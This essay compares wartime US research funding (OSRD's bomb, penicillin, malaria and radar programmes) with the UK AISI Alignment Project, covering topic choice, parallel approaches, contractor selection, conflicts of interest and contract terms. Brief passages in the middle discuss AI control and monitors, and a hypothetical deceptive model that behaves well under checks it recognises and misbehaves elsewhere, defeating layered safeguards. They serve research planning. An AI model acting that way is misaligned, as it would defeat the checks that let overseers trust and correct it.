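NDRC's procedure was good at finding military problems that no laboratory would have come across by itself. It could also give foolish-looking ideas a chance. In his 1968 foreword to Baxter, Bush said that the proximity fuze had seemed absurd and would never have arrived through conventional channels. He was not neutral, but the claim is believable. Its weakness was that a few people chose the problem, designed the project and suggested who should do it. NDRC had recruited most of them through its members' personal networks, so an outsider with a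 good idea had fewer ways to get it considered.

CMR heard from more people, and its reviewers could catch errors that an enthusiastic section might have missed. But laboratories tend to propose what they already want to do, and sometimes nobody applies to work on the most important question. CMR's members visited the front to learn what was needed, and they approached suitable researchers themselves when a problem attracted no proposals. Another likely weakness is that expert graders mark down ideas most experts consider far-fetched.

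Two of OSRD's most important programmes came in by neither route. NDRC inherited the committee on uranium that Roosevelt had appointed in October 1939 after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein. Penicillin reached CMR because Howard Florey, who led the Oxford group that first purified it, came to the United States in 1941 to look for help and convinced CMR's chairman. Florey had been able to treat only five patients, two of whom had died, so a grading committee might well have turned him down. A funder with fixed procedures probably needs someone senior who can approve proposals that arrive outside them.

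The Alignment Project is closer to CMR. AISI publishes a research agenda and researchers apply, although AISI also offers its staff to help shape projects. This should work for questions academics find interesting. It may work less well for dull but necessary jobs, such as repeating another team's safety test on a new model. For those, AISI could talk to the people who decide whether a model is safe to use and then write the project itself, as NDRC's sections did.

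### Would it help win this war?

Bush's first condition for any project was that it should help win World War II. Gross and Sampat, drawing on Bush's biographer, say this is why he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets. He thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time, and that long-range rockets were weapons for some future war. He was willing to fund simpler rockets, and the division working on them was one of OSRD's two largest. In 1968 he argued that Germany, which built the long-range V-2 rocket, would have gained more from jet fighters or anti-aircraft rockets.

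To apply the condition, Bush needed to forecast when each project would finish, and the forecasts for the bomb were poor. In May 1942 the programme's leaders expected a small supply of bombs by July 1944, give or take several months, and they were wrong by a year. Germany surrendered in May 1945, more than two months before the first test explosion, so in a war against Germany alone the bomb would not have met Bush's condition. The condition was still useful, because each project's advocates had to name a date and defend it.

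Alignment has no agreed deadline, but a funder could ask which decision a result would change and when that decision is due. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is most useful before the model's release. A theory of how models acquire their goals may matter more in the long run, but no release date depends on it, so a strict version of Bush's condition would exclude it. The condition therefore suits applied alignment research better than basic research.

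### Five ways to make bomb material

A fission bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor can make from the common form. NDRC's leaders disagreed at first about whether to fund the research. They asked physicists who were not deeply involved in it, who recommended a much stronger effort but warned that useful results would probably take years. Spending tripled but was still only a few hundred thousand dollars. In October 1941 Bush took the question to Roosevelt, explained that the evidence came entirely from laboratory experiments, and got permission to go ahead.

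By the following May, OSRD had five methods in progress. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using centrifuges, gaseous diffusion or electromagnets. The other two made plutonium in reactors, with either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons.

Nobody had planned to keep all five methods. Baxter records that in February 1942 Conant wanted to pursue every method until at least 1 July. He thought that if the electromagnetic method could clearly produce grams a day by then, OSRD might abandon the others or give them very low priority. In May he still couldn't tell which method was best. He told Bush that pursuing all five, and designing the production plants before the pilot plants were finished, might commit $500 million. But he added that unforeseen delays could easily make one method six months or a year slower than another, so discarding some at that stage might mean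 "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

Conant's argument depended on how much a delay would matter. If the bomb would only supplement other weapons, he wrote, the case for spending heavily was much weaker. If it would decide the war, and Germany had a lead of up to a year, a delay of three months might be fatal. In their 2021 paper, Gross and Sampat cite an economic model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz with the same logic, in which a funder should back more attempts at once when the innovation is more valuable or a delay is more harmful. In June Roosevelt approved a plan to back all the methods, at an estimated $54 million for the next fiscal year.

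If OSRD had chosen one method in August 1942, it would have chosen electromagnetic separation. Conant thought it was a month or two too soon to choose, and the committee kept all five methods, although they were competing with synthetic rubber and shipbuilding for people and materials. Over the next few months electromagnetic separation began to look harder and more expensive, and the first chain reaction, in December, made plutonium the favourite. The centrifuge was dropped in spring 1943 and heavy water soon afterwards, and the other three methods all worked.

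With hindsight, some of this was redundant, since any of the three methods would presumably have produced enough material in the end. The extra methods reduced the risk of delay, though it is hard to say how much delay they prevented. They cost little at first. OSRD's research contracts for the bomb came to $19 million, about 1% of the nearly $2 billion the project eventually cost. Most of the expense of running methods in parallel came later, when the Army built full-sized plants for three of them.

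Having five methods did not protect OSRD from mistakes that affected all of them. In 1942 the scientists badly underestimated how much material a bomb would need, which Baxter gives as the chief reason their forecast was off by a year. Every method had to meet the same target, so every method was late. The two plutonium methods also shared the risk that plutonium fission would release too few neutrons for a bomb, in which case both would have failed. OSRD committed huge sums to them before anyone had enough plutonium to rule this out.

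### Natural and synthetic penicillin

The penicillin programme had two routes. One was to grow the mould that makes the drug and increase its yield. The other was to work out the molecule's structure and make it chemically, which promised unlimited amounts at a fraction of the cost.

Four drug companies and an Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, worked on the natural route and shared their results through CMR. The Peoria laboratory found that adding corn steep liquor, a by-product of starch manufacture, increased production tenfold. A new strain of mould doubled it again. The companies also needed a strain that would grow throughout a large tank, because Florey's grew only on the surface of the liquid and would have required hundreds of thousands of flasks. Other microbes kept contaminating the tanks. Making enough penicillin for 200 patients took eighteen months from Florey's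 visit to Peoria.

Baxter's production figures show how suddenly this changed. The average patient needed about a million units, so each figure is also roughly the number of patients a month's output could treat.

| Period | Monthly output, millions of units |
|---|---|
| 1942, average | 10 |
| Spring 1943 | 40 |
| June 1943 | 425 |
| December 1943 | 9,195 |
| June 1944 | 117,527 |
| December 1944 | 293,376 |
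| June 1945 | 646,818 |

Gross and Sampat (2022) take their figures from Baxter but date some of them wrongly. They date output of 425 million units to December 1943 instead of June, and output of 40 million to 1942 instead of spring 1943. With Baxter's dates, output rose about twentyfold in the second half of 1943, just after the War Production Board, the agency in charge of industrial supplies, began helping companies build factories.

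Several companies had been working on synthesis independently. In autumn 1943 a special committee told OSRD that success seemed possible fairly soon, and OSRD organised five universities and ten companies into a joint effort, without paying the companies. When OSRD ended the contracts on 1 November 1945, the chemists had pure crystals and knew which atoms the molecule contained, but not how the atoms at its core fitted together. Gross and Sampat say the effort failed partly because the chemists had trouble getting enough penicillin for testing. Synthesis, the second route, therefore depended partly on the first.

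The synthetic programme may also have harmed the natural one. Gross and Sampat, citing the historian Peter Neushul, report an allegation that companies were slower to invest in plants because CMR might succeed in making penicillin synthetically. This motive is plausible, because companies paid for most of the new plants themselves and a cheap synthetic drug could have made those plants unnecessary. The evidence that they actually delayed is weaker. After the War Production Board took charge in May 1943, many plants were running within six months and all of them within a year, so a long delay after that date is unlikely. Companies may have hesitated earlier, when output was tiny and the outcome much less certain.

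A developer could respond the same way to public alignment research, putting off an expensive monitoring system because a government-funded method seemed about to make it unnecessary. A funder can't eliminate that temptation, but it can avoid promising early results from its more speculative projects.

### Malaria and the drug already on the shelf

More than 95% of America's quinine came from the East Indies, and in 1942 Japan cut off the supply. Baxter estimates that without effective prevention, half the troops in malarial regions would have fallen ill in their first mosquito season. CMR studied atabrine, a German drug already on the market, and also searched for a better drug.

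Soldiers disliked atabrine. It turned their skin yellow, often made them sick, and was reputed to reduce virility. American firms were making it for the first time, by a modified process, and some people suspected that their product was a different, poisonous compound. By autumn 1942 CMR's researchers had proved that the German and American drugs were identical. They then developed a way to measure atabrine in the blood and found that suppressing malaria took six or seven tablets a week, rather than the recommended four. For men who were already ill, a larger dose on the first day made atabrine work as fast as quinine.

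The Army changed its orders. In the five theatres where malaria was common, its incidence among American troops fell from 20.6% in 1943 to 7.8% in 1944. Mosquito control improved over the same period, so the fall wasn't all due to atabrine, but Baxter had no doubt that the drug was the main cause.

Meanwhile, researchers looking for new drugs tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and over 80 in people. Companies contributed some of the compounds in confidence. The human subjects included over 400 prison and reformatory inmates who volunteered, a practice that Gross and Sampat note would not be allowed today. The best result was chloroquine, which gave protection with one tablet a week. It came too late to affect the war but became a major treatment afterwards.

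During the war, careful measurement of an old drug, atabrine, did more good than a search through thousands of new ones. The search was still reasonable, because in early 1942 nobody knew whether atabrine was safe enough to give to millions of men. But atabrine's success is a reason to fund equivalent work in alignment, which would measure how well existing safeguards perform and at what settings, and find out what stops people from using them. Such studies are less exciting than a new method and could easily lose out in a competition for grants.

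The search was also less varied than the figure of 14,000 compounds suggests. Researchers first tested each compound in infected animals, mostly birds. They knew that a drug that failed in canaries might have worked in people, but they had no safe way to find out. Many of the compounds also belonged to a few chemical families. The most promising relatives of quinine, atabrine and the sulfa drugs all suppressed vivax malaria, one of the two common types, but none cured it. So the chemists turned to variations on plasmochin, an older drug that did seem to cure vivax malaria but only at toxic doses.

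### The arithmetic of parallel approaches

OSRD did not always run rival methods side by side. Gross and Sampat observe that radar advanced more through successive improvements, perhaps because its basic science was further along and the task was mainly to refine a technique that already worked. Parallel approaches make more sense when nobody knows which technique will work, and simple probability can help estimate how many to fund.

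If a funder backs *n* approaches whose results are independent, and each has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five approaches and a 30% chance for each, that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

The five approaches might instead all depend on one assumption that has a 40% chance of being false, in which case they would all fail. For each approach to still have a 30% chance of success, it must have a 50% chance when the assumption is true, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The chance of at least one success is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 58%. Reviewing the projects one at a time would not reveal the difference between the two portfolios.

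| Number of approaches, each with a 30% chance | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance if all share the doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 59.9% |

The chance of success cannot exceed 60%, however many approaches of this kind the funder adds. A sixth would raise it by less than one percentage point. A sixth approach that did not need the assumption, with the same 30% chance, would raise it by almost thirteen points, to 71%. Even if that approach had only a 3% chance, it would add slightly more than another one that relied on the assumption. Alternatively, the funder could keep to five approaches and reach a 74% chance of success by basing three on one assumption and two on an unrelated, equally doubtful one.

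A review panel that ranks applications by their individual merits will miss this. It would score the 3% outsider last and probably fund the sixth similar project. It would also probably undervalue a study that tested the shared assumption directly. Such a study might not produce a usable method, but if it found evidence against the assumption, the funder could move the money before all five projects had failed.

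The percentages are invented, and nobody can state real ones for alignment with any confidence. The model also assumes that a funder can recognise success, as OSRD usually could. If each failed approach instead has a 10% chance of looking like a success, the chance of at least one false success among five independent approaches is about 30%, and it rises with every approach added. A portfolio of alignment methods therefore needs a separate budget for checking them, preferably controlled by people who did not develop them.

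### What the Alignment Project's agenda has in common

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* starts from the questions of how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, which researchers call AI control, and how to design systems that don't try. It then sorts problems by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so an economist, a complexity theorist and a benchmark designer can each find a suitable question. AISI also welcomes proposals on problems that are not on the list.

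But researchers in different disciplines can still depend on the same assumption. UK AISI acknowledges that many of its alignment questions concern scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) and debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. It says that the level of detail on these topics reflects what its own teams and collaborators have worked on and doesn't indicate their importance. Applicants may still favor these topics, since a well-described problem is easier to write a proposal about.

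UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many approaches to training safe AI rely on people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Proving theorems about debate and building tests for it are different kinds of work, but both would lose much of their value if weaker judges turned out to be unreliable. The same part of the agenda includes a call for impossibility results, which are proofs that a method cannot work under given conditions. Those proofs would test the assumption that weaker judges are reliable, and on this arithmetic they seem to deserve more money than their chance of producing a usable method would justify.

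A second common assumption is that findings about today's models will hold for later ones. UK AISI points out that most interpretability work is empirical and extrapolates from past behaviour. Like the malaria researchers' canaries, current models are convenient to test but may give misleading results. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes one way this extrapolation could fail, when a model does well on its training objective but acts unsafely in a different setting.

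The table groups some of the agenda's work by what it takes for granted. The groupings are inferences and do not come from AISI.

| Assumption | Work that depends on it | Work that might survive if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker judges can supervise stronger models | Debate, other scalable oversight, control schemes that use weaker models as monitors | Strict limits on what a model can reach or do |
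| Findings about current models apply to later ones | Most interpretability work, results on current benchmarks | Proofs that cover any model meeting stated conditions |
| Models behave in use as they did under test | Evaluations based on behaviour | Control measures designed for a hostile model |

The third assumption is a concern in UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, which includes tests against models that might try to deceive the people testing them. Deception could also link failures that would otherwise be independent. A capable model with harmful aims might behave well under every check it recognised and cause trouble only where it expected none, so several safeguards could fail together. Nothing in the uranium programme could evade checks in this way, so even the 58% in the example could be too optimistic for alignment.

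Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, offer a more systematic way to look for these overlaps. They compare seven representative alignment techniques with seven failure modes, the conditions in which a technique might not provide safety. They point out that defence in depth, the strategy of layering several imperfect safeguards, would add no protection if every technique failed in the same conditions. AISI could draw up a similar grid for the projects it has already funded and use it to choose between applications of similar quality.

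The agenda lists what AISI would like to fund, and the 60 projects it has chosen may be more varied. AISI says it deliberately picked areas that the field underrates. A fund that put most of its money into debate could make alignment research as a whole more diverse if developers and philanthropists were mostly paying for other approaches. OSRD could judge its bomb programme from its own contracts because it was funding most of the American work. AISI controls a small part of a much larger effort, so it needs to find out which approaches developers are already funding before it pays for another.

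## Choosing who does the work

An NDRC section had to suggest who might do the work before it could send the committee a proposal. In June 1940 nobody in Washington had a reliable list of what the country's laboratories could do, so the committee made one that summer.

### The survey that staff called "the Bible"

Jewett, writing as president of the National Academy of Sciences, asked the heads of 725 colleges and universities about their facilities and scientific staff. Conant then wrote to fifty institutions well equipped for advanced research. According to Baxter, Conant asked them to name only the fields in which they were "exceptionally qualified", and to describe any current projects that might have a military use. Carroll Wilson, Bush's aide, had turned the replies into a report by early August. Staff called it "the Bible", and OSRD's business office kept adding to it.

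Conant's restriction was sensible, because a university's claim to be good at everything would not have helped the committee choose. But the universities judged themselves, and only fifty got the detailed questions. A small college with one outstanding chemist could easily have gone unnoticed.

After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, OSRD carried out a similar survey of industry. According to Gross and Sampat, it mainly wanted companies that could take a device from laboratory trials towards mass production and might then manufacture it. NDRC had gone to universities first because it expected weapons orders to overwhelm industry.

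The divisions preferred contractors who could do the work with the fewest additions to their staff, equipment and buildings. They put speed and quality ahead of cost and of spreading the money around the country. For example, when the chemistry division wanted certain arsenic compounds for chemical warfare, it went to a University of Nebraska chemist who had done the most recent important American work on them. The committee also wanted assurance that the work "would be well done", though a good reputation was sometimes enough.

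The office's contractors did not compete on price. In a December 1945 letter to Senator Harley Kilgore, quoted in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (Owens 1994), Bush argued that research contracts could not go out to competitive bidding because neither side knew what the researchers would find or how much the work would cost.

The selection rule tended to reinforce itself. A laboratory that won one contract hired people and bought equipment, so it needed less of either for the next. The rule, if applied strictly, would also have excluded able people who had never worked on the problem. Conant and the chemist Roger Adams ignored it in at least one case, when they asked Werner Bachmann of the University of Michigan to work on explosives. Bachmann knew little about the subject and was dismayed by the request, but within a year he had developed a process that,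 by Baxter's account, saved the government more than $100 million.

### When to build a central laboratory

For many months the chemistry division tried to do without central laboratories devoted to single problems. As the work grew, the division found it harder to bring chemists together, or to visit them often enough to keep them up to date. Baxter points out that even an eminent organic chemist has mastered only a small part of the subject and gains a lot from working beside people with other skills. The division eventually set up sizeable laboratories at five institutions, including the universities of Illinois and Chicago.

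Radar and rockets needed central laboratories from the start. Work on both required airfields, and rocket research also required firing ranges and somewhere to experiment with large quantities of explosive. More generally, Gross and Sampat argue that the parts of a radar system have to work together, so separate groups can't easily divide the job. Malaria research was much easier to divide because one group could make a compound and another could test it, and CMR spread the work across many universities and companies.

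A funder could apply the same reasoning to alignment. Separate groups can work on proofs, or experiment on small models with publicly available weights, without much loss. A central laboratory would make more sense for testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, which is more like radar research because the testers need secure premises, a lot of computing power and close contact with the developer.

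### The Radiation Laboratory

According to Gross and Sampat, NDRC put its radar laboratory at MIT because the institute already had a few scientists with microwave experience, could attract more, and was close to both the sea and Boston's airport, where researchers could test equipment. Work began with about 20 scientists on 10 November 1940, several months before MIT and NDRC had settled the contract. By January they were testing radar sets on MIT's roofs, and in February the Army asked them to make experimental sets for its aircraft. The staff eventually grew to roughly 4,000.

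MIT hosted the laboratory and employed its staff, but few of the people in charge came from MIT. The director, Lee DuBridge, was from the University of Rochester, and his deputy was from the University of Illinois. At the end of the war, only one MIT professor sat on the steering committee. Other universities supplied much of the talent, and the staff included people from 69 academic institutions.

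Bell Laboratories, General Electric and other companies supplied the Radiation Laboratory with components and exchanged technical staff with it. OSRD placed some projects outside the laboratory if they were distinct or sensitive enough. For example, work on radar countermeasures, the jamming and deception of enemy radar, began as a division of the laboratory under Frederick Terman of Stanford. OSRD soon moved the division to Harvard under a separate contract because its aims, staff and security needs were different. It became the Radio Research Laboratory and grew to about 800 people.

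When someone suggested that the Radiation Laboratory had become too big to run efficiently and that NDRC should divide microwave radar among several universities, NDRC refused. It thought a split would make the work less efficient and cause trouble with security and coordination. Henry Guerlac, a historian of wartime radar whom Gross and Sampat quote, added that this was not necessarily true of some fundamental research, which other universities could have taken on more easily. Much alignment research is fundamental in the same sense, so even a funder that wanted a central laboratory for testing would have good reason to leave most theoretical work where it is.

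### Where the money went

Gross and Sampat's contract data show how concentrated the spending became. The table also lists the original NDRC members who held posts at the institutions shown or an affiliate.

| Contractor | Contracts, $ millions | Share of OSRD research spending | Original NDRC member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 106.8 | 23.1% | Karl Compton, president |
| California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | 76.6 | 16.6% | Richard Tolman, graduate dean |
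| Harvard | 29.1 | 6.3% | James Conant, president |
| Columbia | 27.1 | 5.9% | None |
| University of California | 14.6 | 3.2% | None |
| Top ten universities together | 284.0 | 61.5% | |
| Western Electric | 15.2 | 3.3% | Frank Jewett, head of its affiliate Bell Laboratories |
| Top ten firms together | 57.8 | 12.5% | |

Ten of OSRD's academic contractors received three-fifths of its research money, out of about 124 that the Harvard Crimson counted in wartime. Most of this concentration came from the decision to build central laboratories. The Radiation Laboratory accounted for 94% of MIT's total, and research on rockets and guided missiles for 95% of Caltech's. Those two programmes cost about $173 million, or 37% of OSRD's research spending. Without the radar laboratory, MIT would have received about $6 million, slightly less than George Washington University.

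CMR had no central laboratories, and outside reviewers graded its proposals. Three states received 53% of its contract money, compared with 74% for NDRC, though the top ten states still took 89%. Medicine and physics differ too much for this to be a clean test, but it suggests that peer review would have reduced the concentration of NDRC's money without coming close to removing it.

### The charge of self-dealing

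Compton, Tolman and Conant sat on NDRC, the committee that recommended contracts, and their three institutions received 46% of the money. The conflict of interest looks worst in radar. Compton headed the division responsible for detection, and the laboratory went to MIT, where he was president and Bush had been vice-president and dean of engineering. When radar countermeasures had to be housed separately, OSRD moved the group to Harvard, whose president, Conant, chaired NDRC. But the group's leader came from Stanford, and its staff in 1945 included more people from Californian institutions than from Harvard.

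The overlap extended below the committee. The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Serves on National Defense Research* (1940) reported that Conant was assigning the chemistry division's problems with help from W. K. Lewis of MIT and Adams of Illinois. Illinois later got one of the division's central laboratories. On the medical side, CMR's civilian members came from Pennsylvania, Johns Hopkins, Columbia and Harvard, all among OSRD's ten largest university contractors.

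NDRC's leaders expected criticism for this concentration and accepted the risk. They defended it on the grounds that a competition in the autumn of 1940 would have delayed work by months, when the need for speed, as Irvin Stewart put it, "hung like a sword" over the committee. The leaders could also argue that Roosevelt had picked people from leading institutions because those institutions were strong, and that any competent committee would have given those institutions a lot of work. Columbia's funding gives this some support, since it had nobody on the original NDRC and received nearly as much as Harvard.

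The defence is better for the first award than for later ones. Urgency explains why nobody held a competition before opening the Radiation Laboratory, but not why Compton should take any part in a decision about MIT, since he could have left the room without causing a delay. Gross and Sampat describe no rule requiring members to step aside, although there may have been an informal custom of doing so.

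OSRD had other safeguards. The Army and Navy representatives had a vote, and from June 1941 Bush made the final decision. Contracts were short, often six months, and OSRD extended them if progress justified it. Contractors made no profit and committee members drew no salary. But Compton and Conant were still running their universities, and a university can gain reputation, equipment and staff from a contract that earns it no profit. Companies stood to gain more, because a firm that had helped to develop a radar set was well placed to manufacture it, and the armed services had bought more than $3 billion of radar by 1945.

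These safeguards depended on a small group of men who knew and trusted each other. Owens argues that Bush's strategy of centralising management in Washington and leaving the work to private contractors let him mobilise quickly, but also led to the failure of civilian oversight that disappointed him after the war. During the war, combat provided a check that didn't depend on trust, because the Army and Navy would soon have noticed if MIT's radar didn't work. The record is consistent both with honest choices by well-informed people and with a moderate bias towards their own institutions, which nobody at the time had a good way to measure. Alignment funders can't expect a test as clear as combat, so they need stricter rules than OSRD had.

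### An open call in 2025

The Alignment Project took almost the opposite approach to NDRC's. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly one in thirteen applications.

Applicants to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) Alignment Project first sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and their proposed solution, and a list of their five most relevant research outputs. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, a clear route to practical use, and whether the team was likely to deliver. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist. AISI invited people new to the field to apply, but because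 reviewers had little time and little text to judge, they may have relied on track records much as NDRC relied on reputation.

AISI then assigned each shortlisted applicant a specialist, called a "research sponsor", and the two spent about four weeks improving the proposal. Sponsors also judged the expressions of interest but could not sit on the final panel. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that this restriction was meant to avoid "advocacy bias", and that AISI considered conflicts of interest from the first stage. The final panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions. NDRC had no comparable separation of roles.

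Even so, the fund also has ties to a grantee. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and BABL AI's *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK-Led Global Coalition to Advance AI Safety Research* names Bengio as a member of the fund's advisory board. AISI's description of the selection process gives the advisory board no role, and LawZero would be a plausible winner in any competition on AI safety. Still, AISI could easily settle whether Bengio influenced the award by publishing whether he had any contact with the reviewers.

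The awards are also somewhat clustered. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and AISI's announcement together name five Stanford professors on winning projects. AISI set no limit on applications from one institution, and Stanford is strong in the relevant fields, so this is weak evidence of anything, though it does show that an open call doesn't guarantee an even spread of awards.

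AISI's open call was slower than the process at NDRC, which could review a project within a week. AISI opened applications on 30 July 2025, planned to decide in November, and announced the winners in February 2026.

### Recruiting research groups

*Industrializing a small field*, an essay from August 2026, argues that alignment funders rely too much on calls for proposals. It describes these as a "pull" approach, in which researchers fill in a form on a website. In a "push" approach, the funder decides what the field needs, finds people working on something close to it, and asks what they would need to switch. The essay recommends that funders go to computer science departments with enough money to redirect entire research groups, and takes Vannevar Bush as the model.

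The essay's example is a framework by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell for dealing with parties who will cheat if they are unlikely to be caught. Researchers on AI verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping to an agreement about AI, have borrowed the framework. The essay reports finding no public sign that any safety funder had asked either cryptographer to do more. That doesn't prove nobody asked, but Aumann and Lindell are good examples of the kind of people an open call can miss.

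The wartime record supports much of this. Bachmann would probably not have answered an advertisement for explosives chemists. NDRC also invited Linus Pauling to Washington in October 1940, where he heard that the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure oxygen in breathing equipment. A few days later he worked out how to make one using oxygen's unusual magnetic properties, and Caltech got a contract to develop it. Even CMR sometimes approached researchers directly.

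The comparison is weaker in other respects. Bush's group recruited people it knew, but it first wrote to 725 institutions, a step the essay leaves out. The Radiation Laboratory was a new group whose staff left dozens of universities to join it, not an existing group that changed subject. OSRD's ordinary contracts, which paid groups to work on war problems in their own laboratories, are closer to what the essay proposes. Those groups also had the war as a reason to accept. An alignment funder would have to offer more, such as several years of secure money, and even then some groups might only rename their existing work.

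When a funder finds people through a few well-placed insiders, one inattentive insider can block a good idea. In the essay's own history, British scientists worked out that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium and sent their report to Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, who locked it in his safe. Mark Oliphant, a physicist working in Britain, had to fly to the United States and press the case in person. An open call gives outsiders another way to reach the funder.

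More recruitment would not solve every shortage. The essay cites Boyd Kane's related argument that AI safety fellowships turn away over 95% of qualified applicants because there aren't enough mentors. Bringing in senior researchers could help if they agreed to supervise others, but recruiting more juniors would make the shortage worse.

A programme could sensibly use an open call to find ideas that nobody has thought of, and recruit directly to fill gaps it can already name. To recruit well, it would need something like "the Bible", and AISI already has the beginnings of one in the roughly 740 applications it rejected, which came from people who want to work on alignment and have explained what they could do. With the applicants' permission, AISI could search these applications whenever it needed a particular skill. It could then write to strong groups in neighbouring fields that had not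 applied and ask, as Conant did, only what they were exceptionally good at.

### Experts from developers and money from developers

To avoid Jewett's conflict of interest, NDRC would have had to give up much of what he knew about industrial research. Alignment funders have a similar problem, because many of the people who best understand advanced models work for developers, or used to. If funders excluded them all, the remaining reviewers might not know that a proposed method had already failed inside a company.

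An AI developer's employee could tell the panel in writing whether an experiment is feasible or has been superseded, and the panel could let the applicant reply. The employee should not score any proposal that would test the employer's models or a competitor's. The same restriction should apply to former employees who still own shares in the developer, at least until they sell them.

At NDRC, the danger was that Compton would give MIT too much, and anyone could see the result in the accounts. An AI developer may care more about stopping a project, such as an independent test that could embarrass it just before a release, and a rejected application leaves almost no public trace.

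Donations raise the same concern. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that its grant paid for more of the projects that AISI had already vetted, so the company's assurance that its money would not affect the choice of projects seems credible. But the guidance for the first round allowed each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria, and the original backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. There is no evidence that either company used this power to help or harm anyone. In a future round, AISI could withhold this power from developers, or publish which funders scored which proposals and whether their scores changed any decision.

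Money can also affect the choice of topics, even if no one changes a score. OpenAI argues that developers are well placed to do research that needs their strongest models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders are especially useful for conceptual and theoretical work. This division of labour is reasonable for inventing methods, but if a public fund also followed it for testing, only developers would check their best models. A fund that takes developers' money should therefore set its research agenda before it accepts donations, and reserve some of its public money for tests that no donor has requested.

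### Checks for favouritism

The simplest check for favouritism is to record every tie before scoring begins, then compare the success rates of applications with and without ties. A tie might be a panel or advisory board member who works at the applicant's institution, or a donor who has invested in it. Suppose 40 of 800 applications have such a tie and the overall success rate is 7.5%. With no favouritism and no difference in quality, about three of the 40 would win. Chance alone would produce eight or more wins less than 1% of the time, but six or more about 8% of the time. Favouritism that doubled an applicant's chances would produce about six wins, which could pass unnoticed in a single round, so a funder should pool results across rounds.

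A gap between connected applicants and others might also mean that the connected ones were better. Cases where the selection board departed from the outside reviewers' ranking are more informative. If those departures usually help institutions with ties, the board should have to explain them. Another test is to send a second panel a sample of the proposals with the names removed. If famous universities do much worse without their names, the first panel was probably rewarding reputation. Some difference would be legitimate, because a team's experience affects whether it can carry out the project.

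A central laboratory's accounts alone would be misleading. MIT's 23% share of OSRD's spending would have triggered any warning based on the accounts, although most of the laboratory's leaders came from elsewhere. A funder should also check who holds the senior posts, how many institutions the staff come from, and whether anyone without a stake in the host reviews the contract before each renewal.

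To detect pressure from developers, the fund needs to track proposals to test a donor's products, starting from the first expression of interest. It should compare their success rate with that of similar proposals about other companies' models. It should also note when an applicant drops such a test after talking to a sponsor, and ask the applicant why.

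## Writing the research contract

After choosing a contractor, NDRC had to put in writing what the government was paying for, and in the summer of 1940 it had almost no precedents to follow. Irvin Stewart, who ran the business side, sought advice from the Civil Service Commissioner, who sent him to Oscar Cox, assistant general counsel at the Treasury, which had been advising other defence agencies. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* treats Cox's expertise as essential to OSRD's success as a contractor.

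### A problem, a report and a date

The clause that set out the contractor's duties was short. According to Stewart, whom Gross and Sampat quote, the contractor agreed to carry out studies and experiments on a given problem and to send the committee a final report by a specified date. NDRC stated the objective in general terms and left the method open so that the wording wouldn't get in the way of the work. Bush called this "giving a man his head", and he thought it quite compatible with agreeing on the man's objectives first.

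In his December 1945 letter to Senator Kilgore, Bush ruled out competitive bidding for research contracts. He wrote that these contracts also could not contain specifications, restrict the methods of research or require a performance bond, which is money a contractor forfeits for failing to deliver. The contractor fulfilled the contract by applying its skill and facilities to the problem and reporting the results.

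Bush had some reason to present this as the only possible arrangement. According to Hayadan's *America in Test Tube*, a popular history of American science funding, Kilgore wanted broader democratic control over research and stronger public rights in inventions. In practice, OSRD contracts could be more specific than Bush's letter suggests. Pauling (1942), for example, wrote to Stewart about his oxygen meter and offered to supply one instrument of the new type as part of the contract.

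An alignment contract could copy the wartime clause almost word for word. For example, a contractor might agree to study whether a weaker model can spot sabotage in code that a stronger model has written, and to report by 30 June. Requiring a monitor with a 95% detection rate would be worse, because the easiest way to reach 95% is to test the monitor on obvious sabotage. The report would matter more than it did at OSRD, because the Navy could try out Pauling's meter, while an alignment funder may receive only the report. The contract should therefore also require the code, the data and an account of what failed.

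### Starting work on a letter

OSRD contracts took a long time to draft. Stewart wrote that contractors "almost invariably" began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

Pauling's case shows how long the wait could be. He opened the discussion in a letter of 18 June 1941. On 25 July Bush authorised him to go ahead, on the understanding that a contract for $4,250 would follow as soon as possible. Nearly seven months later Pauling had done three-quarters of the planned work and still had no contract, so he wrote to Stewart asking for one. He wanted the $4,250 "unallocated", meaning not divided in advance between salaries, wages and supplies. He also asked Stewart to keep the old project number so that he could use supplies he had bought under a wartime priority certificate.

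The letter of intent saved Pauling months, but Caltech presumably had to cover the costs in the meantime. A rich institution could cover $4,250. A new non-profit with four salaries to pay might not be able to, so a funder that relied on such letters would favour applicants with money in the bank. The funder could avoid this by making the letter a binding promise to pay costs up to a limit, say the first three months of salaries.

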